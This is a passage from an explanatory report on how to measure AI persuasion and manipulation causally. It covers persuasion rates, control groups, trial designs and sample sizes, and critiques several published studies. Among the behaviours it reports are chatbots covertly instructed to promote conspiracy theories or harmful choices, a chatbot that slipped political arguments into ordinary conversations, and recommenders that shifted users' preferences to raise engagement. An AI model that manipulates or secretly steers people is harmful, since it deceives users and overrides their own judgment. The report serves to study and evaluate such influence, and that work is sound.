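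On real data, the formula can give a rate above 100%, which is impossible. Jun and Lee reanalysed an experiment that offered some people free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, using 701 participants who answered a follow-up survey. About 35% of those offered the newspaper voted for the Democratic candidate for governor, compared with 30% of the rest. The offer raised the share who regularly read a newspaper only from about 50% to 56%. The formula therefore implies that reading a newspaper persuaded 110% of the people it could have persuaded. Jun and Lee estimated that the rate was between 7% and 63% for the whole population, and 81% for people who read only because of the offer, with an 80% confidence interval from 12% to 100% for the latter.

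*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* also recalculates some of the rates in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey. Door-to-door canvassing in New Haven had a published persuasion rate of 15.6%. The data show only that the rate was at least 4.3% for the whole population, or at least 8.6% for people who spoke to a canvasser because of the experiment. The published figure could still be right, but the abstract of the paper's final version concludes that the common measure often overstates the causal rate.

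This problem disappears in a chatbot trial where everyone has the conversation they were assigned. The formula then gives the causal rate, as long as the chat moves nobody in the wrong direction.

### What a trial leaves unknown

A randomised trial can't test that condition completely. Suppose 60% of the control group reject a statement and 64% of the treated group do, and ignore sampling error. Let a be the share of people whom the chat moves towards rejection and b the share whom it moves away. The trial shows only that a − b = 4 points. Since 36% of the treated group accept the statement, b can be anything from 0 to 36 points, and a can be anything from 4 to 40. These are the two extremes:

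| Out of 100 people | Nobody moves away | As many move as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reject with or without the chat | 60 | 24 |
| Reject only because of the chat | 4 | 40 |
| Accept only because of the chat | 0 | 36 |
| Accept with or without the chat | 36 | 0 |

Both columns produce 60 rejections without the chat and 64 with it, so a trial of any size would give the same result for both. But the chat changes 4 answers in the first column and 76 in the second. The share moved towards rejection equals 4% only if nobody moved the other way. From these totals alone, the persuasion rate could be anything from 10% to 100%.

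The same reasoning gives a range of 15% to 45% for Model B, which overlaps with Model A's. Model B has the larger average effect, but Model A might still have moved more people towards rejection, with most of that effect offset by others it moved away from rejection.

Evaluators can sometimes narrow the range with information collected before the chat. Suppose half the participants had said beforehand that they were certain the statement was false, and all of them reject it in both groups. Among the other half, 20% reject it without a chat and 28% after one, which gives the same overall figures of 60% and 64%. The chat changed nobody's answer to a rejection in the first half. In the second half, it did so for between 8% and 28% of people, so the range for all participants is 4% to 14%.

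Economists use "no backlash" for the assumption that a message pushes nobody away from the view or action it promotes. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2026) shows that without this assumption, dividing a positive average effect by the share of people not already convinced gives only the lowest possible persuasion rate. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the message. A reminder to vote probably drives few people away from the polls, but an argument about abortion or immigration could easily make some opponents more opposed.

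The same paper distinguishes the forward persuasion rate, described above, from the backward rate. The backward rate is the share of people giving the desired answer after the message who would not have given it otherwise. This is useful for interpreting a manipulation score because it is the share of the model's points that came from influence. If there was no backlash, influence accounts for 4 of Model A's 64 points, or about 6%, and 15 of Model B's 45, or 33%.

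### What people would have come to like anyway

A control group can supply the counterfactual for a single chat. The counterfactual is harder to find for a recommender system, which may shape a user's tastes over months while those tastes also change for other reasons.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to separate forecasting from steering. The researchers wanted to know how preferences would develop if users could see and weigh all the available content. Since no one can do that, they used a recommender that shows items at random as a stand-in, and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen to infer how preferences change, then used it to simulate the same users under other recommenders. They scored each recommender's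 items twice, once by the preferences users had developed under it and once by those they would have developed under the random one.

| Recommender | Score by the preferences it produced | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at immediate engagement | 5.71 | 2.01 |
| Aims at long-term engagement | 7.49 | −1.09 |
| Aims at long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 4.57 |

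The second recommender got the highest engagement by shifting users towards content they would otherwise have disliked. The penalty removed most of this shift but also reduced engagement somewhat.

The users were simulated, and the researchers designed the environment so that recommenders would benefit from shifting preferences. The scores above also rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which no company can observe in real users. When the researchers estimated preferences from behaviour instead, the second recommender still ranked below the third, but its score by natural preferences was 2.05 instead of −1.09. A company relying on that estimate would have seen that the second recommender was worse than the third, but not how bad it was. A random feed is also an imperfect stand-in for having no recommender, since it too shows people things they might not have looked for.

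These measures, like the average treatment effect, don't show whether the influence was manipulative. A music service that introduces someone to jazz causes a departure from her natural shifts, but she may welcome it. Hardt and colleagues say that power and harm are distinct concepts, and that inferring one from the other requires further argument.

Carroll and colleagues set out four dimensions of manipulation in 2023. The following year, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can change what its users want. Each either risked encouraging influence that users would not want or made the system too cautious.

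## Which experimental designs isolate what the model caused?

Every measure described so far, from the average treatment effect to the persuasion rate, requires an estimate of how people would have answered without the model. Several experimental designs can provide this estimate, but they differ in what they randomize and therefore in what they measure. Some are established practice in trials of AI persuasion. Others combine familiar elements but have no known example in a published AI evaluation.

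| Design | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses people and topics, then chance decides who gets the chat | Influence on the people and topics it chose | Established when researchers or participants choose; no known example where the model does |
| Two-by-two trial: who picks the topic, and whether the model persuades | Selection and influence, separately | No known example |
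| Forecasts recorded before assignment and scored in the control group | Prediction skill | No known example |
| Chance decides which side the model argues | The gap between the two directions | Established |
| Replay of a conversation written for someone else | How much depends on adapting to the listener | No known example, but close relatives exist |
| Chance decides who is offered the chat, and people may ignore it | Effect of the offer, and effect on those it reaches | Established in social science, recently applied to a chatbot |

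### Let the model choose, then toss a coin

In the simplest design, the model reads people's profiles and picks whom to talk to, on which topic, and which answer to steer them towards. The evaluator records these choices. A coin toss then decides whether each chosen person has the persuasive chat or a placebo conversation of similar length on an unrelated topic. Afterwards everyone answers the same question.

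The difference between the groups estimates the model's average influence on the people and topics it chose, but is weak evidence of its influence on others. The design assumes that the model's choices are final before the coin toss assigns people to groups. If the model can drop reluctant people after learning that they are in the chat group, selection again biases the estimate. The design also assumes that people in one group don't affect people in the other, and that similar people drop out of each group.

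Random assignment with a comparison group is now normal in this field. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave about a third of their participants a version without AI and divided the rest between two differently instructed chatbots. Studies less often let the model choose anything first. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned each participant a political issue. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a debate experiment with 820 people, randomly assigned both the topic and the side. Such trials can measure a model's influence, but not its skill at choosing.

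Random assignment isolates only the effect of what is randomized. After participants rated their beliefs and settled on a topic, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups talked to the same AI agent, but only one saw warnings about its tactics. Comparing the groups therefore measures the effect of the warnings. It can't show how much the agent influenced participants, because there was no group without the agent.

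### A two-by-two trial

An evaluator may also want to know how much a model gains from choosing its topics. One coin toss can decide whether the model or a random draw picks the topic, and a second whether the model then persuades or holds a placebo conversation. Suppose these are the shares of people who end up rejecting a statement:

| | Placebo | Persuasion | Effect of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
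| Topic chosen by the model | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Topic chosen at random | 30% | 42% | 12 points |

Influence accounts for 6 of the 36 percentage points between the model's 66% and the 30% of people who reject random statements anyway. The other 30 points, which are the gap between the two placebo groups, come from selection. An evaluator who compared only the 66% and the 30% would attribute all 36 points to the model's influence.

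The 36 points also equal 12 points of influence on random topics plus the 24-point gap between the two persuasion groups. Both sums are correct, but only the first describes what the model caused in the conversations it chose.

When this model chooses its own topics instead of getting random ones, its score rises from 42% to 66%, but it moves half as many people. This is partly because its chosen topics leave fewer people to convince. If the chats pushed nobody the other way, the persuasion rates are nearly the same, at 15% (6 of 40) on its own topics and 17% (12 of 70) on random ones.

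*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) has some parts of a two-by-two design. Participants in one group discussed a proposition they had chosen themselves, for a total of 106 rounds, and participants in another discussed a standard one, for 32. But the experiment filled its groups by quota and used a single control condition of nine rounds for both kinds of topic. A full two-by-two design would need a control group for each kind, and the model would have to choose the propositions instead of the participants.

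### Forecasts sealed before the coin toss

The two placebo groups show that the model picked favourable topics, but not how well it can predict individuals. To measure that, the evaluator can ask the model before the toss for the probability that each person will reject the statement if left alone. The evaluator stores the forecasts where nobody can change them and later scores only those for people in the control group.

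Scoring forecasts about the treated group too would reward a model for influencing people. For example, Model A's forecasts looked better after its chats only because the chats had made some of them come true.

The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Rejection counts as 1 and acceptance as 0, and lower scores are better. A model that gives everyone a 60% chance of rejecting, when 60% reject, scores 0.24. A model that correctly gives half of them a 90% chance and the other half 30% scores 0.15. Both predict the same total number of rejections, but the second better separates the people who are likely to reject from those who aren't.

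This design assumes that the placebo conversation does not change the relevant belief and that participants never see the forecasts, which might influence their answers. It cannot test a forecast of how much a conversation would change one person's belief. The evaluator can test such forecasts for groups by sorting people according to the change the model predicts and comparing treated with untreated people within each group.

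Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, reviewed 113 works published since 1999, looking for studies that check forecasts of how a person will respond to a system's actions. In nine, the main experiment measured a real person's response to an action that the system or the researchers chose. Only two of these scored a forecast made without knowledge of the response, one in a tutoring game and one on people's trust in a robot. None of the 25 works on language models did so in any experiment. The review is a sample of the field, and a late, targeted search found both of the qualifying studies, so others may exist.

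The tutoring study also shows that better predictions don't always lead to better results. Its forecasts of learners' behaviour improved, but the teaching policy chosen using them earned less reward.

Jiang and Wang propose a test for a negotiating assistant. At a fixed point, the assistant could either concede an item or repeat its offer with a reason. It records its estimate of the chance that the other person will accept after each message, and a coin toss decides which one to send. Its forecasts must then be more accurate than two simpler ones, one based on the conversation but not the message, and the other based only on how often each message works on average. Nobody has yet run this test. No known AI manipulation evaluation seals forecasts of people's untreated answers and scores them on a control group.

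### Arguing either side at random

Another way to remove the benefit of prediction is to randomly assign the answer the model argues for. A model gains nothing by picking statements that most people reject if it has to defend them in half of its conversations and argue against them in the other half. Noise, drift and regression to the mean affect both groups of conversations alike, so they cancel when the evaluator compares the groups.

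If the model is instructed to argue against a statement with one group and for it with another, the difference between the groups is the sum of two effects, which can't be separated without a placebo group. Suppose 66% reject the statement after the model argues against it and 57% after the model argues for it. The model's instructions made a difference of 9 points. If 60% of a placebo group rejected the statement, 6 of those points would come from arguing against it and 3 from arguing for it.

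*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that used this design, with 3,996 American adults in total. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model summarised it in one sentence, and only people who rated their confidence in that summary between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. If they had instead sent believers to one chatbot and sceptics to the other, the groups would have differed from the start.

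| Chatbot | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Change when told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed (Study 1) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments (Study 3) | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | +20.9 | −18.5 |

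In Study 1, participants were randomly assigned to two groups, and the groups moved about 26 points apart. Because assignment was random, this gap is strong evidence of influence. It is harder to tell how much of the gap each chatbot caused, because no group had a neutral conversation. For that comparison, Costello and colleagues relied on earlier experiments with the same set-up, in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs.

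The paper's claim that true arguments had no consistent advantage depends on how much of the change in belief the chatbots caused. If belief in Study 1 would have risen by one point anyway, the chatbot promoting conspiracies raised it by 12.6 points and the one debunking them lowered it by 13.1, so the debunking chatbot had the larger effect instead of the smaller one. The difference between the chatbots was larger in Study 3, and a one-point drift would not reverse it.

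In Study 1, 16% of people who talked to the debunking chatbot moved at least 40 points towards its side, compared with 7% for the promoting chatbot. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in changing minds this much. But the average starting belief was 55, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could fall by 40 points but not rise by 40.

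Participants whom a chatbot had urged to believe a theory were all told afterward that it might have lied, and had a second chat that rebutted its false claims. In Study 1, their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Because all of them received the correction, we can only compare their belief before and after it, though a fall that large is unlikely to be noise.

Study 4 also asked people to write a social media post about the theory before and after the chat. After debunking, the share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22. The chatbots promoting conspiracies had much less effect on posts. Claude and Grok each raised the share of supportive posts by about 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. The study measured stated intentions to publish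 because the researchers did not want anyone to spread conspiracy theories.

### The same design in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that supported either Harris or Trump before the 2024 American presidential election. The 2,306 participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them, and explained why. Each then had three exchanges with a chatbot whose candidate was chosen at random.

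Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) found gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points. If the two chatbots in each country were equally effective, each moved people by about half the gap.

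In Canada and Poland, the researchers also varied how the chatbot argued. Telling it to avoid facts cut the gap by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. Telling the Polish chatbot not to adapt to the person made no clear difference.

A separate experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, used two designs. It randomly assigned 193 people without extreme views to a chatbot that argued either for or against the proposal, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart. Strong opponents had little room to become more opposed, so they got either a chatbot arguing for the proposal or a control chatbot. The chatbot arguing for the proposal raised their support by 14.8 points more than the control did. Strong supporters got either a chatbot arguing against the proposal or a control, and the difference was 5.6 points. The control group is essential for people with extreme starting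 views, because regression to the mean would move some of them towards the middle without any argument.

Among people in the Polish experiment who began 100% certain to vote, certainty fell slightly after they talked to a chatbot that supported their own candidate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to regression to the mean, since someone at the top of the scale can only stay there or go down.

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered again. The researchers compared each person's change straight after the chat with the change that remained at follow-up, and estimated that about a third of the effect had lasted. Because this estimate does not compare randomised groups, random error in the answers can produce a similar result. Someone whose first answer was unusually low will tend to give higher answers on both later occasions, even if her view never changes. If the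 three answers have independent errors of equal size and nobody changes their mind, the estimated share that "lasts" can come close to a half, even after adjusting for the first answer. Comparing the randomised groups is safer. With that comparison, Lin and colleagues found that about a quarter of the original effect remained, or less than one point on the scale, and could not distinguish it from zero.

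Accounts differ on whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they did. According to the paper's supplementary methods, the researchers told the American participants beforehand that the AI was neutral, and revealed its instructions afterwards. If the methods are right, the American result concerns people who had less reason to be on their guard.

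### Replaying someone else's conversation

The chatbots in these experiments could adapt to what each person wrote. To measure the effect of adapting, an evaluator could give one group a live chat, a second group a replay of the chatbot's lines from someone else's conversation, and a third group a placebo. The difference between the replay and placebo groups estimates the effect of the words, and the difference between the live and replay groups estimates the added effect of adapting them, including any gain from pressing an argument when a person begins to waver.

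This reading assumes that badly fitting replies don't themselves make a conversation less persuasive, which is doubtful. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), a study of charity appeals, found that messages personalised for the wrong recipient did worse than generic ones. A replayed conversation could therefore fail to persuade because its replies are awkward, and an evaluator would overestimate the value of adapting. Adding a fourth group that gets a good generic argument would help separate the harm of a poor fit from the benefit of adapting. No published AI evaluation seems to have replayed whole conversations, so the study's mismatched appeals are the closest known equivalent to a replay trial.

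Established designs remove one possible cause of persuasion at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomly assigned people to a dialogue or a fixed message, and randomised whether the model had their personal data. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) either told the persuader the target's state of mind or left the persuader to work it out. OpenAI's o3 did no worse with human targets when it had to work this out, but it failed to persuade a perfectly rational computer program under the same condition. Its success with people therefore seems not to have depended much on working out what they thought.

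### When people can avoid the chat

Outside the laboratory, people may never open a chatbot or raise the topic it is meant to discuss. Comparing those who do with those who don't would reintroduce selection bias. To avoid this, researchers can randomise who is offered the chatbot and compare everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not. This gives the intent-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not a person received it.

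Suppose an evaluator offers a chatbot to 1,000 of 2,000 people, chosen at random, and half of them use it. If 62% of those with the offer reject a statement and 60% of the others do, the intent-to-treat effect is 2 points. The evaluator can go further by treating assignment as an "instrument", something random that changes who has the chat. If the offer affects only people who use the chatbot, their average effect must be twice as large:

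complier average causal effect = intent-to-treat effect / difference in the share exposed = 2 / 0.5 = 4 points

The complier average causal effect is the estimated effect of using the chatbot on people who use it only because they were offered it. Besides random assignment of the offer, it depends on two assumptions. The exclusion restriction is that the offer changes beliefs only by leading people to use the chatbot. Monotonicity means that nobody would use the chatbot without the offer but avoid it with the offer. The estimate doesn't cover people who would ignore the chatbot either way.

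*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) calculated both the intent-to-treat effect and the complier effect of a chatbot secretly instructed to slip arguments about a universal basic income into everyday conversations. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations. The instructions raised the share of people who met at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intent-to-treat effect by that increase gives the complier effect, which was about twice as large, at 0.068. The division doesn't make the estimate more certain, and the 95% confidence interval for the complier effect ran from zero to 0.136.

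Chatbots can fail to comply as well. In Costello's fourth study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. Belief in that group fell by 14 points. This is the effect of giving GPT-5.2 the instruction, which a company worried about misuse would want to know, but it doesn't measure how persuasive the model is when it complies. Dividing the 14 by 0.21 would imply that the conversations where it complied lowered belief by about 65 points. That result is absurd because the exclusion restriction fails. The instruction also led to conversations in which the model argued against the theory, and these lowered belief.

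Dropping the conversations in which the model disobeyed its instruction would not solve the problem, because the people in them may differ from the rest. In Study 3, where GPT-4o refused less often, Costello and colleagues estimated in which conversations the model would have obeyed either of the two opposite instructions, and compared only those. The debunking chatbot's advantage shrank from about 6 points to 3. They treat this result as exploratory.

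Excluding participants who never find a partner can also bias a comparison when human partners are scarce. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people assigned to a human persuader found a partner less often than people assigned to an AI, because a human had to be free. The researchers report that this did not change whom they analysed. If they had excluded everyone without a partner, the human group would have contained an unusually large share of people who arrived at quiet times.

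### How many people a trial needs

Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so detecting a small effect takes many people. For a yes-or-no answer with equal groups, in which shares p₀ and p₁ reject the statement, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size. For Model A, whose chats raised rejection from 60% to 64%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2304) / 0.0016, or about 2,300 people per group.

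*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI stories about policy risks, aimed for only 300 people per group with the same power and significance level because it was designed to detect a larger effect. Its target was 0.23 standard deviations, while Model A's 4 points are about 0.08 standard deviations.

In the two-by-two trial, detecting the 6-point effect takes about 1,000 people per group, and detecting the 12-point effect takes about 250. Showing that the two effects differ takes about 2,000 in each of the four groups, because the sampling errors of all four add up. Arguing both sides requires fewer people. If Model A could also lower rejection by 4 points, to 56%, the two directions would differ by 8 points, and fewer than 600 people per group would be enough to detect that difference.

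Asking people for their opinion before the chat can reduce the number of participants needed even further. Most of the variation in final answers comes from differences that existed before the chat, and adjusting for the first answer removes much of it. If the first answer explains a share R² of the variation in the final one, the required sample shrinks to about 1 − R² of its original size. With an R² of 0.5, Model A's requirement would fall from 2,300 people per group to about 1,150.

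In the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues' statistical model explained 94% of the variation in participants' final preferences, almost all of it from their first answers. The estimated effect was 2.9 points, with a standard error of 0.44 points. Without the first answers, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points, and the effect would have been indistinguishable from chance with the same 2,306 people. Matching the original precision would have taken about 16 times as many participants.

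The benefit of asking people beforehand depends on how evaluators use the first answer. Subtracting it from the second adds noise if the correlation between them is below 0.5, but adjusting for it in a regression avoids this problem in a large trial. Asking first may also make people reluctant to contradict themselves. The comparison between groups would still be fair, but it would measure influence on people who had just committed to an answer.

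## What should the AI be compared with?

Every design in the previous section subtracts the control group's result from the AI group's, so the same chat can have different, equally correct results depending on what the evaluator has the control group do. Suppose 40% of people reject a statement after a chat with an AI model. If 20% reject it without any contact, the chat had an effect of 20 points. If 30% reject it after reading a leaflet that makes the same case, the chat's effect was 10 points larger than the leaflet's. If 40% also reject it after talking to a human campaigner, the AI has no advantage over the campaigner.

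| What the AI is compared with | What the comparison measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Everything the encounter changed | Whether the arguments or the mere act of chatting changed it |
| Placebo conversation | What discussing the topic added | Whether a leaflet would have done as much |
| Static text | What the AI added to ready-made information | How far the text itself moved people |
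| Neutral assistant | What a hidden goal added to ordinary AI help | Which of the two assistants moved people |
| Human persuader | Whether the AI outdoes a person | Whether either of them moved anyone |
| Another model | Which model moves people further | Whether either of them moved anyone |
| Informed group deliberation | Whether opinions move as they do after balanced discussion | How much the AI caused |

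### No contact, or a chat about something else

Using a control group that receives no message gives the most inclusive measure of influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a propaganda experiment in which about 24% of people who had read no article agreed with a thesis statement, compared with 47% of those who had read a propaganda article written by a human. The article therefore raised agreement by about 23 percentage points.

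A placebo conversation, in which the control group talks to the chatbot about something unrelated, isolates the effect of discussing the topic itself. Both groups spend ten minutes typing, guess what the researchers are interested in, and learn what a chatbot is like. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured how six models moved opinions on 65 policy proposals. Six of its twelve topics concerned chatbots, and ten minutes with a chatbot could change someone's view of chatbots whatever they talked about. The researchers therefore assigned each of their 4,088 American participants a 25% chance of talking to the model about travel instead. Velez and colleagues also used a placebo chat in their eight-week field experiment.

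A placebo conversation subtracts the effect of chatting itself, which can be a drawback. If chatting makes people trust chatbots more, and they then favour looser rules for them, that is a real effect of the chatbot. Evaluators should subtract it if they want to know whether the arguments worked, but not if they want to know how widespread chatbot use will change opinions about AI.

A placebo chat can also change people's answers. Suppose 40% of people support a fuel tax without any chat, and 46% support it after a chat in its favour. A placebo chat about holidays might remind some people of the damage flying does and raise support to 42%, which would cut the estimated effect from 6 points to 4. A placebo chat about commuting might lower support to 39% and raise the estimate to 7.

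Porter and Velez (2021), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently and have little evidence to guide their choice. When researchers don't know exactly which side effects a placebo should cancel, Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebos. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 5,000 placebo texts, and ran two experiments with 2,975 people in total. A chatbot trial could do something similar by drawing each control participant's topic at random from a long list. This would prevent one odd topic from deciding the result and stop researchers from picking a convenient one. But averaging can't remove an effect that all the placebos share, such as what people learn about chatbots by using one.

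### Google DeepMind's one-sided cards

Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation used static text as its control. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one each on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. There were 10,101 participants, who first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated their support for a proposal, in finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they stated a preference between two invented supplements.

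Chance then decided which of three conditions each person entered:

- **Explicit steering.** Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering.** Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards.** Participants turned over cards of text and did not talk to an AI.

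The cards were one-sided too. In finance, for example, a participant saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other. The comparison therefore measures Gemini's effect beyond that of one-sided text. If the chats and the cards had worked equally well, the study would have found no effect, even if both had influenced many people.

The researchers counted belief change in two ways, depending on where a person started. Someone who started on the opposite side of 50 from the goal "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Someone who started at 50 or on the goal's side "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could also act on their final view by making a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to consult an adviser, and by putting bonus money behind their choice.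 They learned afterwards that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a flip are the number of people who flipped divided by the number who could have flipped but didn't. The odds ratio divides the odds in an AI group by the odds in the card group, so a ratio of 1 means people who could flip were equally likely to do so in both groups. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

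| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79† |
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04† / 0.73 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20† / 1.16† | 1.07† / 1.05† |
| Commitment of money | 1.25† / 1.25† | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16† / 1.02† |

Gemini beat the cards by the most in finance and by the least in health, where the version with non-explicit steering strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

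Comparing the study's two AI groups with each other provides a second baseline, which measures what the instruction to manipulate added. In the policy experiments, an AI judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet none of the four outcomes differed clearly between the two groups. In the health experiments, however, explicit steering produced more flips and more strengthened beliefs. The frequency of manipulative techniques is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI will influence people.

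Some techniques were associated with more belief change and others with less. For example, appeals to fear and guilt were less common in conversations where people moved towards Gemini's goal. But nobody randomised the techniques within a group, and Gemini may have used appeals to fear when a person was already resisting.

### A control that works too well

An odds ratio can fall because the AI did worse or because the control did better. If 40% of the treated group flip, their odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. Compared with a control group in which 20% flip, with odds of 0.25, the odds ratio is 2.67. Compared with one in which 30% flip, with odds of 0.429, it is 1.56. The AI's conversations and their results are identical in both cases. (The ratio of 2.67 does not mean that people were 2.67 times as likely to flip, since 40% is only twice 20%.)

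Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the weak results in health, where the cards moved people more than they did in the other two domains. The health cards purported to carry reviews from focus groups, which participants may have found more appealing than the analysts' views on the finance cards or the summaries of search results on the policy cards. The counts in the paper's appendix give these percentages:

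| Share whose belief changed | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened after the cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Strengthened after explicit steering | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Flipped after the cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Flipped after explicit steering | 49% | 65% | 55% |

Explicitly steered Gemini strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio was lower in health (1.04) than in finance (4.76). This difference in odds ratios is due entirely to the card groups used as controls. If only 17% of people had strengthened their belief after the health cards, as in finance, the odds ratio in health would have been about 7. For flips, the cards explain only part of the difference. With finance's card group as the control, the health odds ratio would rise from 1.42 to about 2.3, still below finance's 3.44.

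This doesn't prove that Gemini is as persuasive about health as about money. People may hold their views on invented supplements so loosely that any text would persuade them, or they may have changed their views even without information. If half of the health participants would have strengthened their preference anyway, the cards and Gemini both had little effect, but if only a tenth would have, both had a large one. The study had no group without information, so its odds ratios can be used to rank the three domains only by how far Gemini outdid the cards in each.

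The researchers offer another explanation, which could also be true. Participants found the health conversations less helpful and more repetitive than the others. Under non-explicit steering, they rated Gemini's helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 in health, 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to its instructions and become duller to talk to.

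The study's country results also lack a baseline. Participants in India differed from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but for these tests the researchers pooled people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read the cards. The differences show that some populations changed their answers more readily than others. They don't show that the AI had more influence on those populations.

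### An assistant without a hidden goal

The control group can also get the same AI without the hidden goal, instead of a different medium. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns. The neutral version had instructions to serve the user. The second version secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and the third did the same but also had a list of established psychological tactics.

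In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to the manipulative version and in 13% after the neutral one. The list of tactics barely changed these rates, much as explicit steering made little difference in Google DeepMind's policy experiments.

However, the neutral version also influenced people's choices. In the financial problems, people who talked to it switched to the best option in 32% of cases, compared with 5% for the manipulative version. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the harm done by the manipulative version with the help given by the neutral one. This is the right comparison for a company choosing between two sets of instructions, because its customers will get one or the other. But it overstates how much worse off the manipulative version leaves people than if they had decided alone.

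The neutral assistant may also have done some harm. In the paper's results section, 28.3% of its financial cases ended in a switch to a harmful option. Sabour and colleagues concede that biases in GPT-4o may have influenced people even without a hidden goal, and noise in the ratings could also have produced some of these switches. Suppose 20% of people would have switched without any chat. Then the neutral assistant raised the rate by about 8 percentage points, and the manipulative one, at 61%, raised it by 41. If 35% would have switched anyway, the neutral assistant prevented some harmful switches, and the manipulative one raised the rate by only 26 points. A group that rated the options twice with no chat in between would have shown how many people switch anyway.

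The paper's abstract gives the neutral version's rate as 35.8%, which conflicts with the results section. It also gives the manipulative version's rate as 62.3% instead of 61.4%. The odds ratio is about 3 if the abstract is right and about 4 if the results section is right, and most of that difference comes from the neutral version's rate.

### Skilled human persuaders

Comparing an AI with people is useful to anyone who might replace one with the other. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the largest such comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about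 something non-political, which provided a common baseline for measuring every persuader's effect.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the placebo chat (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
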